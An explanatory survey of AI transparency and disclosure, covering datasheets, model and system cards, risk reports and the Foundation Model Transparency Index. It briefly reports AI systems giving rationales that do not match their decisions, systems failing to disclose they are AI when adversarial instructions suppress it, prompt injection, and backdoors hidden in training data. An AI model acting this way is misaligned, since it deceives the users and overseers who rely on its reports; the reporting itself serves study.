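# Disclosure as a Means to AI Transparency: Human Disclosure, System Disclosure, Deception and Information Overload

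## What is disclosure, and how does it differ from transparency?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is transparent when people can find out and understand what they need to know about it. Disclosure is the act of giving out information about the system. A company discloses information when it publishes its test results for a chatbot. Information can also come from the chatbot itself, for instance when it outputs a reason for an answer. Disclosure is a means to transparency, but it does not always achieve it. A company may publish hundreds of pages that do not improve readers' understanding, or that mislead them.

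Calls for insight into automated decisions go back at least to the computer scoring of consumer credit in the 1970s. By 2019, transparency had become the most common principle in AI ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies and found transparency in 73, though they counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency. Many of the guidelines recommend that developers disclose more, but they differ widely on what to disclose, with recommendations including source code, how developers use data, a system's limitations and investments in AI.

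### What there is to disclose

A bank might use AI to score loan applications. The *training data* are the examples the system learns from, in this case records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Training produces the *model*, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an application, into a result. The model consists mostly of *weights*, which are numbers that training adjusts until the results fit the examples. A *hyper-parameter* is a setting that the developers choose and training does not learn, such as how many times to run through the data. The *output* is the result the model returns, such as a credit score or, for a chatbot, a paragraph of text. The AI *system* is the model together with the software around it.

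*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford audit that scores AI companies on 100 points of public information, includes IBM's estimate that one of its Granite models cost $10 million, of which $2 million went on searches for good hyper-parameters. A rival developer would read such figures closely, but they would be of no use to a loan applicant.

### The goal and the act

Official definitions of transparency differ in how much they depend on the recipient. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards agency's risk management framework, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. A company could largely meet this definition by publishing documents, although NIST adds that "meaningful" transparency suits the information to the recipient's role and knowledge. ISO/IEC's international standard,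 *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), requires that stakeholders *receive* relevant information. The definition by Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) in *IEEE P7001*, a draft standard for the engineers' association IEEE, is more demanding. It requires a system or its designers to transfer information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the recipient.

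The recipient matters because an organisation can open its files and still leave its audience uninformed if nobody in that audience can understand them. Heald called this nominal, as opposed to effective, transparency, a distinction that *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) applies to AI. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a product's uses, test results, risks and limits, are an example. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Only 29% of ordinary users knew of system cards or had used them, against 73% of the people who build AI products. Most of the ordinary users came from an online research platform, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than the average person, so the figure for the general public may well be lower.

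*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that people who treat transparency as an objective property of a system in isolation end up with token disclosures that serve no particular purpose.

Transparency is difficult to measure if it depends on the recipient's understanding, because checking whether readers understood a document is much harder than checking whether a company published it. Winfield and colleagues try to address this with a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At each level, an assessor decides whether the system has a required property. The assessor is still inspecting what the designers have supplied, however, and does not find out what users understood from it.

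A transparent system can still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, as NIST points out, but transparency makes it easier for people to notice these problems.

### Openness is something else again

Openness means that the developer lets anyone download the model's weights, and sometimes the training data and code as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* distinguishes openness, which it defines as public access to at least the weights, from transparency, which is public access to information. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), people often conflate the two.

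Openness and transparency tend to go together. In the 2025 index, the five companies with open flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones on average. But Writer, which does not release its weights, scored 72 out of 100, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open developers that year, averaged about 25.

One reason is that a model's weights, a very long list of numbers, reveal little about where they came from. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a developer truthfully reported what it paid its data workers. Somebody has to supply that information. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of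 a language model's training. Releases with open weights met 5.19 of the criteria on average. Releases whose developers also gave substantial access to data and code met 16.07, partly because that access itself counts toward the score. But access to data does not guarantee a description of it, and none of the 14 releases in this more open group met the criterion on the mix of languages in the training data.

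*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) uses "transparency" and "openness" as synonyms, but its argument gives a reason to distinguish them. Even if a developer publishes the weights, the data and the whole training process, an outsider cannot confirm that the weights came from that data, because training runs on the same data do not give identical results and few organisations could afford to repeat one. A malicious developer could also hide a backdoor in a few of the enormous number of documents. Users of a model that is about as open as possible must therefore still take the developer's word on something they need to know.

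Transparency requires more openness for some audiences than for others. OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* asks AI developers and operators to commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure", but does not generally extend this to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because these may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. That seems right for a loan applicant but less convincing for an auditor. Shen and colleagues argue that some policy goals require access to the data, at least through a yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the training set.

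### An ideal, and the parties who disagree about it

The most useful attempt to clarify these terms is *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, a literature survey by Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023). They complain that researchers, companies and regulators use "transparency" for everything from privacy notices to reproducible experiments, and so misunderstand each other. Ideally, they argue, users and other stakeholders would have the tools to decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions deserve trust. Information that serves this purpose has three qualities. It is *user-appropriate* if the recipient can understand its content, style and level of detail. It is *user-centred* if it helps explain the behaviour that users observe when they use the system. It is *honest* if it is true and as comprehensive as necessary, and the system's builders or owners do not intend it to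 deceive.

A disclosure can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose the bank turns an applicant down. A statement that the system is right nine times out of ten may be honest and easy to follow, but it doesn't explain the refusal. A complete printout of the calculation would be true and specific to the case, but almost no applicant could understand it. An explanation that cites a short credit history would be clear and specific to the applicant, but false if the score depended mainly on their postcode.

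Mei and colleagues also list what different parties want out of transparency:

| Party | Some of its aims |
|---|---|
| Deployer (whoever puts the system to use) | lead users to some action, increase use of the system, keep it working |
| Developer | understand and debug the system, predict how it will behave in the real world, improve it |
| Data owner | inform people about the collection and use of data, protect trade secrets, respond to worries about misuse |
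| Regulator | evaluate the fairness of predictions, demonstrate compliance, manage risks to society |
| User | understand the system's logic, judge whether it deserves trust, protect personal data |
| Society | know a system's strengths and limits, overcome fear of the unknown, encourage ethical use, reduce bias |

Many of these aims conflict, and Mei and colleagues conclude that no means of transparency can satisfy everyone. The bank, as deployer, wants refused applicants to accept the decision and keep using its services, while the applicant wants to know whether the decision is worth contesting. An explanation that makes the refusal sound final helps the bank but doesn't help the applicant decide whether to contest it. Lay users such as the applicant also don't choose the means of transparency, because owners, developers and deployers do.

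The survey by Smith and colleagues complicates this picture somewhat. Users, builders and policymakers gave much the same answers about what matters most to them when they use AI tools, and accuracy and privacy came first in all three groups. But only 28% of users felt that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The conflict may therefore have less to do with differing ideas of transparency than with who can shape it. However, the builders answered as individuals. Smith and colleagues did not ask the builders' employers what they would give up in sales or trade secrets, and Mei and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to those losses.

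### Four means in two pairs

Mei and colleagues define four means of disclosure that appear in the literature. *Human disclosure* is information that people provide to make an AI system easier to understand, such as the demographics of a dataset, which developers may record in a structured document called a datasheet. *System disclosure* is information that the system itself outputs for the same purpose, such as a rationale, which is a statement of reasons in ordinary language. *Deception* is the disclosure of misleading content, whether intentional or unintentional; their example is a dishonest disclosure that overstates a system's performance. *Information overload* is the disclosure of so much information that it overwhelms people, as when a developer gives users the hyper-parameters instead of information they can use. In this scheme, human and system disclosure contribute to transparency,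 while deception and information overload detract from it.

As a list of alternatives this does not quite work. A vendor who exaggerates a system's test results engages in human disclosure and in deception at once. "Human" and "system" name the source of a disclosure, while "deception" and "overload" name ways for it to fail. The four terms fit better in a grid:

| | Deception | Information overload |
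|---|---|---|
| Human disclosure | A vendor overstates how well its system performs | A developer hands ordinary users a list of hyper-parameters |
| System disclosure | A system generates a rationale that does not match its decision | An interpretability tool produces charts that tire and confuse the people who use them |

The examples are Mei and colleagues' own, except for the one on interpretability tools, which are programs that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. That example is based on earlier research that Smith and colleagues review, and it doesn't fit neatly into one category. Even technical users could tire of such tools and misread them, but data scientists also gained a false sense of security, so the same charts would also count as deception.

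The rows can also overlap. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports tests in which current AI systems did not reliably disclose that they are AI, and adversarial instructions easily suppressed the disclosure. If an operator instructs a chatbot to pass as human, the system produces the misleading sentence because a person decided to mislead.

Intent does not reliably distinguish deception from information overload, because either can be deliberate or inadvertent. Mei and colleagues do separate them by intent at one point, writing that powerful parties can mislead others "deliberately through deception or inadvertently via information overload", but the rest of their paper does not support this distinction. Their criterion for deception covers unintentional misleading, and they warn that rationales that fail to match a system's decisions can contribute to "unintentional deception". They also describe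 a deliberate use of overload, in which a company could bury customers in the technical details needed to reproduce its results, knowing that they have neither the means nor the wish to do so, and count on the quantity of information to make the system look robust.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) draws a parallel distinction between pitfalls, which are explanations that harm users although their designers meant well, and dark patterns, which are deliberate tricks. A designer who knows about a pitfall can use it deliberately, which makes it a dark pattern. A misleading explanation has the same effect on the user whether or not the designer intended it, but intent matters a great deal for blame and probably for the remedy, since a well-meaning developer will usually fix the explanation once somebody points out the problem.

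Deception and overload are better distinguished by their effect on that person. Deception leaves them with a false belief, while overload leaves them unable to find or use the true information they were given. Overload can then turn into deception, as it does with the customers who take a mass of technical detail for proof of quality. Their belief is unfounded even though every sentence they received was true.

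Mei and colleagues remark that too little disclosure may leave people unsatisfied, but they do not list withholding information among their means, and the grid has no cell for it. If the bank refuses the loan without giving a reason, it has neither deceived the applicant nor overloaded them with information, yet the applicant still cannot find out why they were refused.

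## What do people write down about datasets and models?

In 2018 researchers proposed several standard forms for disclosing information about AI systems, some for datasets and some for models. Developers still use these forms, and leading companies now also publish much longer documents.

### Questions about a dataset

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed datasheets for the data behind AI systems. Their datasheet has more than fifty questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset.

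| Group | What the dataset's creators record |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom, and who paid for it |
| Composition | What each item represents, how many there are, what is missing or wrong, and whether the data could identify people |
| Collection process | How and when they obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people concerned consented |
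| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | What people have used the dataset for, and what nobody should use it for |
| Distribution | Who can have the dataset, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, corrects errors and keeps older versions available |

One composition question in a datasheet is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set. A bank's records of past loans are such a sample, because they show whether borrowers repaid but not whether the people the bank refused would have. A model trained on these records may therefore misjudge applicants who resemble the refused ones, and a developer who received the records without a datasheet could easily overlook the gap.

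Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting data and then answer each group at the relevant stage. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also advise against automating the process, because they want creators to reflect on what they are doing while they can still change it.

An early version of the form had a separate group of legal and ethical questions. When Gebru and colleagues tried it on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid that group, so the layout of a form evidently affects what people are willing to disclose. In response, the researchers spread the group's questions across the others. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones, which creators can answer without making a legal judgment.

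The main readers of a datasheet are other developers. Mei and colleagues argue that lay users benefit indirectly, because a developer who knows how a dataset was created can describe the resulting system more honestly. A datasheet does not prove anything about the data, and Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend it as verification.

The datasheet format is still in use and still changing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding questions about security, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a datasheet for every training dataset they add to their registries.

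### Who spoke, and who did the labelling

A general form can leave out details that matter for language datasets. For example, a speech recogniser works better for people who resemble the speakers in its training data. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposed a *data statement*, which describes the people behind a language dataset in more detail.

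A data statement gives the variety of language in a dataset, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, and explains how the dataset's creators chose the texts. It describes the speakers, including writers, by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. It gives the same details about the annotators, who label the data, because their backgrounds affect how they perceive what they read. It also covers the circumstances in which the words were produced, including the time, place and intended audience. Any later paper that uses the dataset includes a summary of the statement in 60 to 100 words.

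Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. Some of the labels came from 16 experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism, racism and other forms of discrimination combine. Thirteen of the experts were women, and 12 had Danish as their only native language. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to a single Australian television show. A developer who knew only that the dataset contained English tweets with hate-speech labels would probably not guess these details, which affect how well a filter trained on the dataset would work elsewhere.

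The researchers had not contacted the people who wrote these tweets, and they knew only the country of residence of the other 1,065 annotators, who were online crowdworkers. Bender and Friedman recorded these gaps in the statement. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, say that, as a general rule, authors should document a dataset even when information is missing, and state what they do not know. They recommend drafting the statement before collecting any data. Their form is the third version and has 17 elements.

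### What a datasheet revealed about BookCorpus

Developers can also fill in a datasheet years late, or other people can do it for them. BookCorpus is a collection of books from Smashwords, a website for self-published ebooks. Google used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it to train GPT models. Its creators had described it in a short paragraph and six summary statistics. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) answered the datasheet questions for them.

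The creators no longer offered the dataset to the public, but Bandy and Vincent obtained the files through a security flaw in the creators' website. The files contained 984,846,357 words, exactly the published figure, so they were very probably the original dataset or close to it. Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that Google and OpenAI had trained on the same version.

The creators had reported 11,038 books. Bandy and Vincent compared the contents of files with the same name and found only 7,185 different books. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, including six that appeared five times. Another 98 files were empty. The creators had said they included only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, which suggests that many had lost part of their text.

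Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of all books listed on Smashwords in April 2021. The dataset's creators had published a count of the romance novels, so anyone could have worked out the share, but they gave nothing to compare it with. The comparison is rough, because the Smashwords figure dates from several years later and includes paid books. The imbalance still matters for a language model, since romance novels often contain explicit scenes, and a model trained on them could produce similar text for people who do not expect it.

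BookCorpus's creators had described its books as free, but many authors had limited what readers could do with them. A notice that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times, and an instruction for readers who had not bought the book to buy a copy appeared 788 times. Bandy and Vincent concluded that distributing BookCorpus violated the copyright restrictions on many books, though they left the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts. They also found that the books' authors had not consented to the use of their work.

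Anyone with the files could have counted the duplicates and copyright notices, and the datasheet gave Bandy and Vincent a reason to do so. But the files did not show when the creators collected the books, who did the work or how they were paid, so Bandy and Vincent could only answer those questions with "unknown". Creators need to answer such questions themselves, preferably while they still remember the details.

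### From describing data to sharing it

Bandy and Vincent could correct the number of books because they had the data. Outsiders usually have only a description of what went into a commercial model. Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure about training data, two that provide descriptions and three that provide access to the data itself.

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it can answer |
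|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data's size, sources and processing, and of any personal or copyrighted material | Does the training data include personal information? |
| 1b. Supply chain information | An account of how the developer obtained the data, under what licences, and who worked on it for what pay | Did the people who labelled the data receive fair pay? |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the data | Is my book in there? |
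| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or samples from it | Does the data represent the people the system will serve? |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset | Is the developer's description of the contents accurate? |

A novelist would have needed only membership access to find out whether BookCorpus contained her book. A random sample would have revealed the dataset's large share of romance, but it could easily have missed the duplicates. By Bandy and Vincent's counts, a random sample of 100 files would contain no repeated book about two times in three. They needed full access to establish how many different books the dataset contained.

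A higher level of disclosure does not always include everything in the levels below it. Someone with the whole dataset can work out its size, search it for a document and draw samples from it, but will not necessarily learn about consent, licences or pay. Bandy and Vincent, for example, had every file but could not say who had collected the books. An auditor may therefore need both the data and an account of where it came from.

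Membership access can give ambiguous answers because documents overlap. If a web page in the data quotes half of another page, it may be unclear whether the quoted page counts as being in the data. The person who asks also has to trust the answer, because confirming it requires access to the data.

Even full access to the training data would not show how a model performs for a particular group of people, so somebody has to test the model. Developers can compensate for an unbalanced dataset, for example by giving more weight to examples from a minority, and a model can be biased even when its training data was representative. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

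### Model cards

The standard format for such results is the *model card*, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, designed as a document of one or two pages to accompany a finished model. It has nine sections:

1. **Model details:** who developed the model and when, its version and its type.
2. **Intended use:** the tasks and users the developers had in mind, and uses they advise against.
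3. **Factors:** the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect how well the model works.
4. **Metrics:** the measures of performance, and why the developers chose them.
5. **Evaluation data:** the datasets used for testing.
6. **Training data:** ideally the same detail as for the evaluation data.
7. **Quantitative analyses:** the test results, broken down by the chosen factors.
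8. **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them.
9. **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know, such as groups missing from the tests.

The breakdown of results is the most important part, because a good average can hide poor performance for some people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting results for single characteristics, such as gender, and for combinations, such as gender and age.

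"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The model missed a larger share of men's real smiles than women's. For older men, it also had a high *false discovery rate*, which is the share of reported smiles that are wrong. A table by gender alone would have hidden this problem with older men. According to the card, the model should not be used to infer emotions, and the tests did not cover skin type, which was not labeled in the photographs.

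Their other example was a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for one version could badly mislead users of another. In the card, the developers described the training data only briefly, as proprietary material that included comments from online forums. Mitchell and colleagues allow this when the full details are confidential, but they still ask for basic information about the groups in the data.

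Model cards have become the standard way to document AI models, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, has adopted the format. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) describes software that regularly compares published cards with a reference template, both to score the cards and to keep the template up to date.

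### System cards and risk reports

One or two pages of documentation may be enough for a smile detector. A general-purpose chatbot can write software, give medical advice or act on a user's behalf, and its behaviour also depends on the safeguards around the model. Leading developers publish system cards for such products.

A current example is the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Documentation that covered only the model would leave out this difference.

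The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card in order. The card starts with a summary of the model's training, followed by evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. These evaluations cover biological threats, the model's general capabilities (including a report by the outside evaluator METR), and the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions. Later parts cover cybersecurity, safeguards against harmful requests, and the model's safety as an agent that carries out tasks by itself. One danger for such agents is *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The card also assesses the model's welfare.

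Little of this resembles the 2018 template, which focused on how accurately a model works for different groups of people. Much of the Claude card concerns what the model could do if people misused it or if it acted on its own. Developers may also leave some of the basic facts that belong at the top of a model card out of a long system card. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the June 2026 release of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

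Developers also revise these documents. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for those June models, Anthropic corrected several figures that had the wrong product name and changed which setting it reported as Fable 5's best on one test. A reader who quotes a system card therefore needs to note the version.

A system card accompanies a new product, whereas a *risk report* periodically assesses the dangers of a company's systems. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic considered how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and the precautions in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules on what the reports contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them.

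The second report, 186 pages long, came out in August 2026 and covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. A form about a single model has no obvious place for a months-long failure in the company's operations.

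Mowshowitz had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that the company did not leave out the most alarming information, which readers cannot check from its report.

### Does a form from electronics suit AI?

Critics can object that the comparison with electronic components is misleading, because a capacitor does one job that engineers know how to test, while a dataset may end up in products its creators never imagined. Some datasets also change by the second. Another limitation is that the forms describe the parts of a system separately. *A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* (2024) points out that datasheets and cards leave out the machinery and processes around an AI component, and that the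 accuracy of their free-text answers depends on the writer's honesty and experience. Standard headings may also not suit the people who fill them in. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) cites a study in which practitioners added technical details to a standard form despite instructions not to.

Gebru and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that electronic components also end up in systems whose behaviour is far removed from what each part does, and that small, seemingly harmless variations in a single part can have serious consequences for the whole. They also expect creators to adapt the questions. For data that changes constantly, for example, creators could record the number of items per second instead of the total. *A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* likewise concedes that the forms' simple structure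 makes them easy to extend.

A shared form also makes it easier to compare datasets or models, and it may remind people of things they would otherwise leave out. Some evidence for this comes from statements in which researchers report how they used AI in their papers. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) asked 31 academic authors to write such a statement with and without a structured form. With the form, the statements were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the criteria for completeness. The study was small and did not involve datasets or models, and a more complete statement is not necessarily more accurate.

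The reply is convincing on flexibility but less so on testing. International standards specify how manufacturers must test electronic components, so buyers know what the numbers on a datasheet mean. Machine learning had no standard stress tests when Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, and their format lets developers choose the measures as long as they explain the choice. The researchers doubted that, at least in the near term, anyone could standardise the cards enough to prevent misleading results, and they recommended using the cards alongside independent audits.

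## How much do developers disclose in practice?

Developers who use these forms still decide which questions to answer and how fully. They may skip a question, answer it vaguely, or give an answer that others can check. Counts of disclosure differ partly because researchers treat these cases differently.

An answer counts as missing if the developer leaves it out or declines to give it. In 2024, the AI company AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its main model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It gave no figure for its 2025 model, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

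Developers can answer a disclosure question without telling the reader anything useful. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a company that sells software for detecting objects in cities. The company wrote that its training datasets were "collected with proprietary methods" and exceeded the best practice in its industry. A city cannot tell from this answer whether the images show streets like its own.

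A checkable answer gives enough detail for somebody else to test it. IBM reported that one of its Granite models scored 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaks of personal information on a safety test called ATTAQ, where higher scores are better. IBM also published the code and prompts for its risk tests, and the Granite models are open, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

Some precise answers cannot be checked. One vendor told governments that its chatbot had a precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90%, but did not explain how it had tested this, so a buyer could not confirm the figure.

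### Cards on Hugging Face

The largest counts of model documentation come from Hugging Face. In October 2022 the platform hosted 74,970 models, and *What's documented in AI?* found model cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers searched the cards for key terms to see which sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards included information on training, but only 17% covered limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. Software had generated most of the environmental sections. Even among the filled-in evaluation sections, only 27% presented any results.

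Model cards have since become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) reports that over 31% of models lacked a card in March 2025. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, though their quality varied widely.

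Many of these cards contain little information. The median card in Laufer and colleagues' data was 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters. When developers adapt an existing model, they tend to write a shorter card than the original developer did and to rely more often on templates or automatically generated text.

There is little sign that the content has improved. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), software extracted information on about 98,000 models. It found a description of limitations for 17% of the models, a safety risk assessment for 10% and energy consumption for 19 models. These figures are probably too low, because the software found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests that it missed some of what developers had written. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports much better coverage of technical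 matters in a sample of 100 cards. Over 90% included the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% contained nothing on interpretability, or how the model arrives at its results.

Estimates for training data vary even more. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that developers named the training datasets in the metadata of only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models. But that count includes many models that hardly anyone uses, and it omits developers who named their data only in the model card's text.

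Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads, which comes closer to what users encounter. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Over that period, people moved from small models that classify text or images to much larger ones that generate them, so the drop does not mean that the same developers became secretive.

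Many datasets on Hugging Face also lack cards, including 34.7% of the 3,338 datasets that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* covers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only 27.6% of datasets on the platform declare a licence in a form that software can read. The other datasets may well have licences, but developers have to search for the terms.

A model card's contents seem to depend heavily on who made the model. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the cards of models that write code on how well they covered the ethical sourcing of data. Most included little about social and labour matters, such as the people who produced the data. Scores were similar within a model family but varied widely between families, from an average of 0.87 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to 2.58 for BigCode's models.

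### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A keyword search cannot reliably tell a vague answer from a useful one, and Hugging Face does not host the leading closed models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers both open and closed models, and people judge the answers. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot.

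The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each by disclosing what the researchers specified. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into a model, including data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

In 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did. They compiled reports on six more companies from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies had a week to respond, and their corrections and additional disclosures helped raise scores by an average of 9.71 points.

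A score out of 100 doesn't show which information a company disclosed, and an organisation chart counts as much as the results of the company's risk tests. A company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it. IBM and Writer did very well on the indicators about usage, probably partly because of this rule, since both said they lacked detailed information from the businesses that deploy their models.

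### What the index found

The average score was 40.69. IBM's 95 was the highest in the three editions of the index, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Small fall | Businesses | Company |
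| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Both | Researchers |

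By these scores, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30, rather than the 25 that one part of the index paper gives.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, meeting 15% of the indicators on average. They met 25% of the indicators on how people use the model and 26% of those on computing power. They disclosed much more about acceptable-use policies (69%) and safeguards for products built on their models (75%).

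Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

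Disclosure of training data was still incomplete in 2026, even among open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases. None came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open-source AI calls for.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 on the index, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers may demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product. But all four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which made it easier to score well. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the others averaged 25.

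Companies that wrote reports scored higher partly because their staff know things that researchers cannot find. But the companies that did not write reports were probably less transparent anyway. They also did worse on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a log of changes to the model, meeting 3.5 of them on average against 4.6 for the others. Writing a report does not guarantee a good score either, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all wrote one and averaged only 36.

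### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall reflects changes both in what companies disclosed and in what the researchers measured. For 2025, the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and kept 9 the same. They also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

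The list of companies also changed, which accounts for most of the 17-point drop. The four newcomers averaged only 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only about five or six points, partly because of the new criteria.

Some companies disclosed less than before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a provider. Meta had previously said it used 16,000 chips of a particular type. For its newer Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

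Smaller losses of detail do not always lower a developer's score. AI21 Labs previously listed the exact numbers of two types of chip. In 2025 it reported using "about 1,500 processors" of three types, with a rough split between manufacturers, but its score on that indicator stayed the same.

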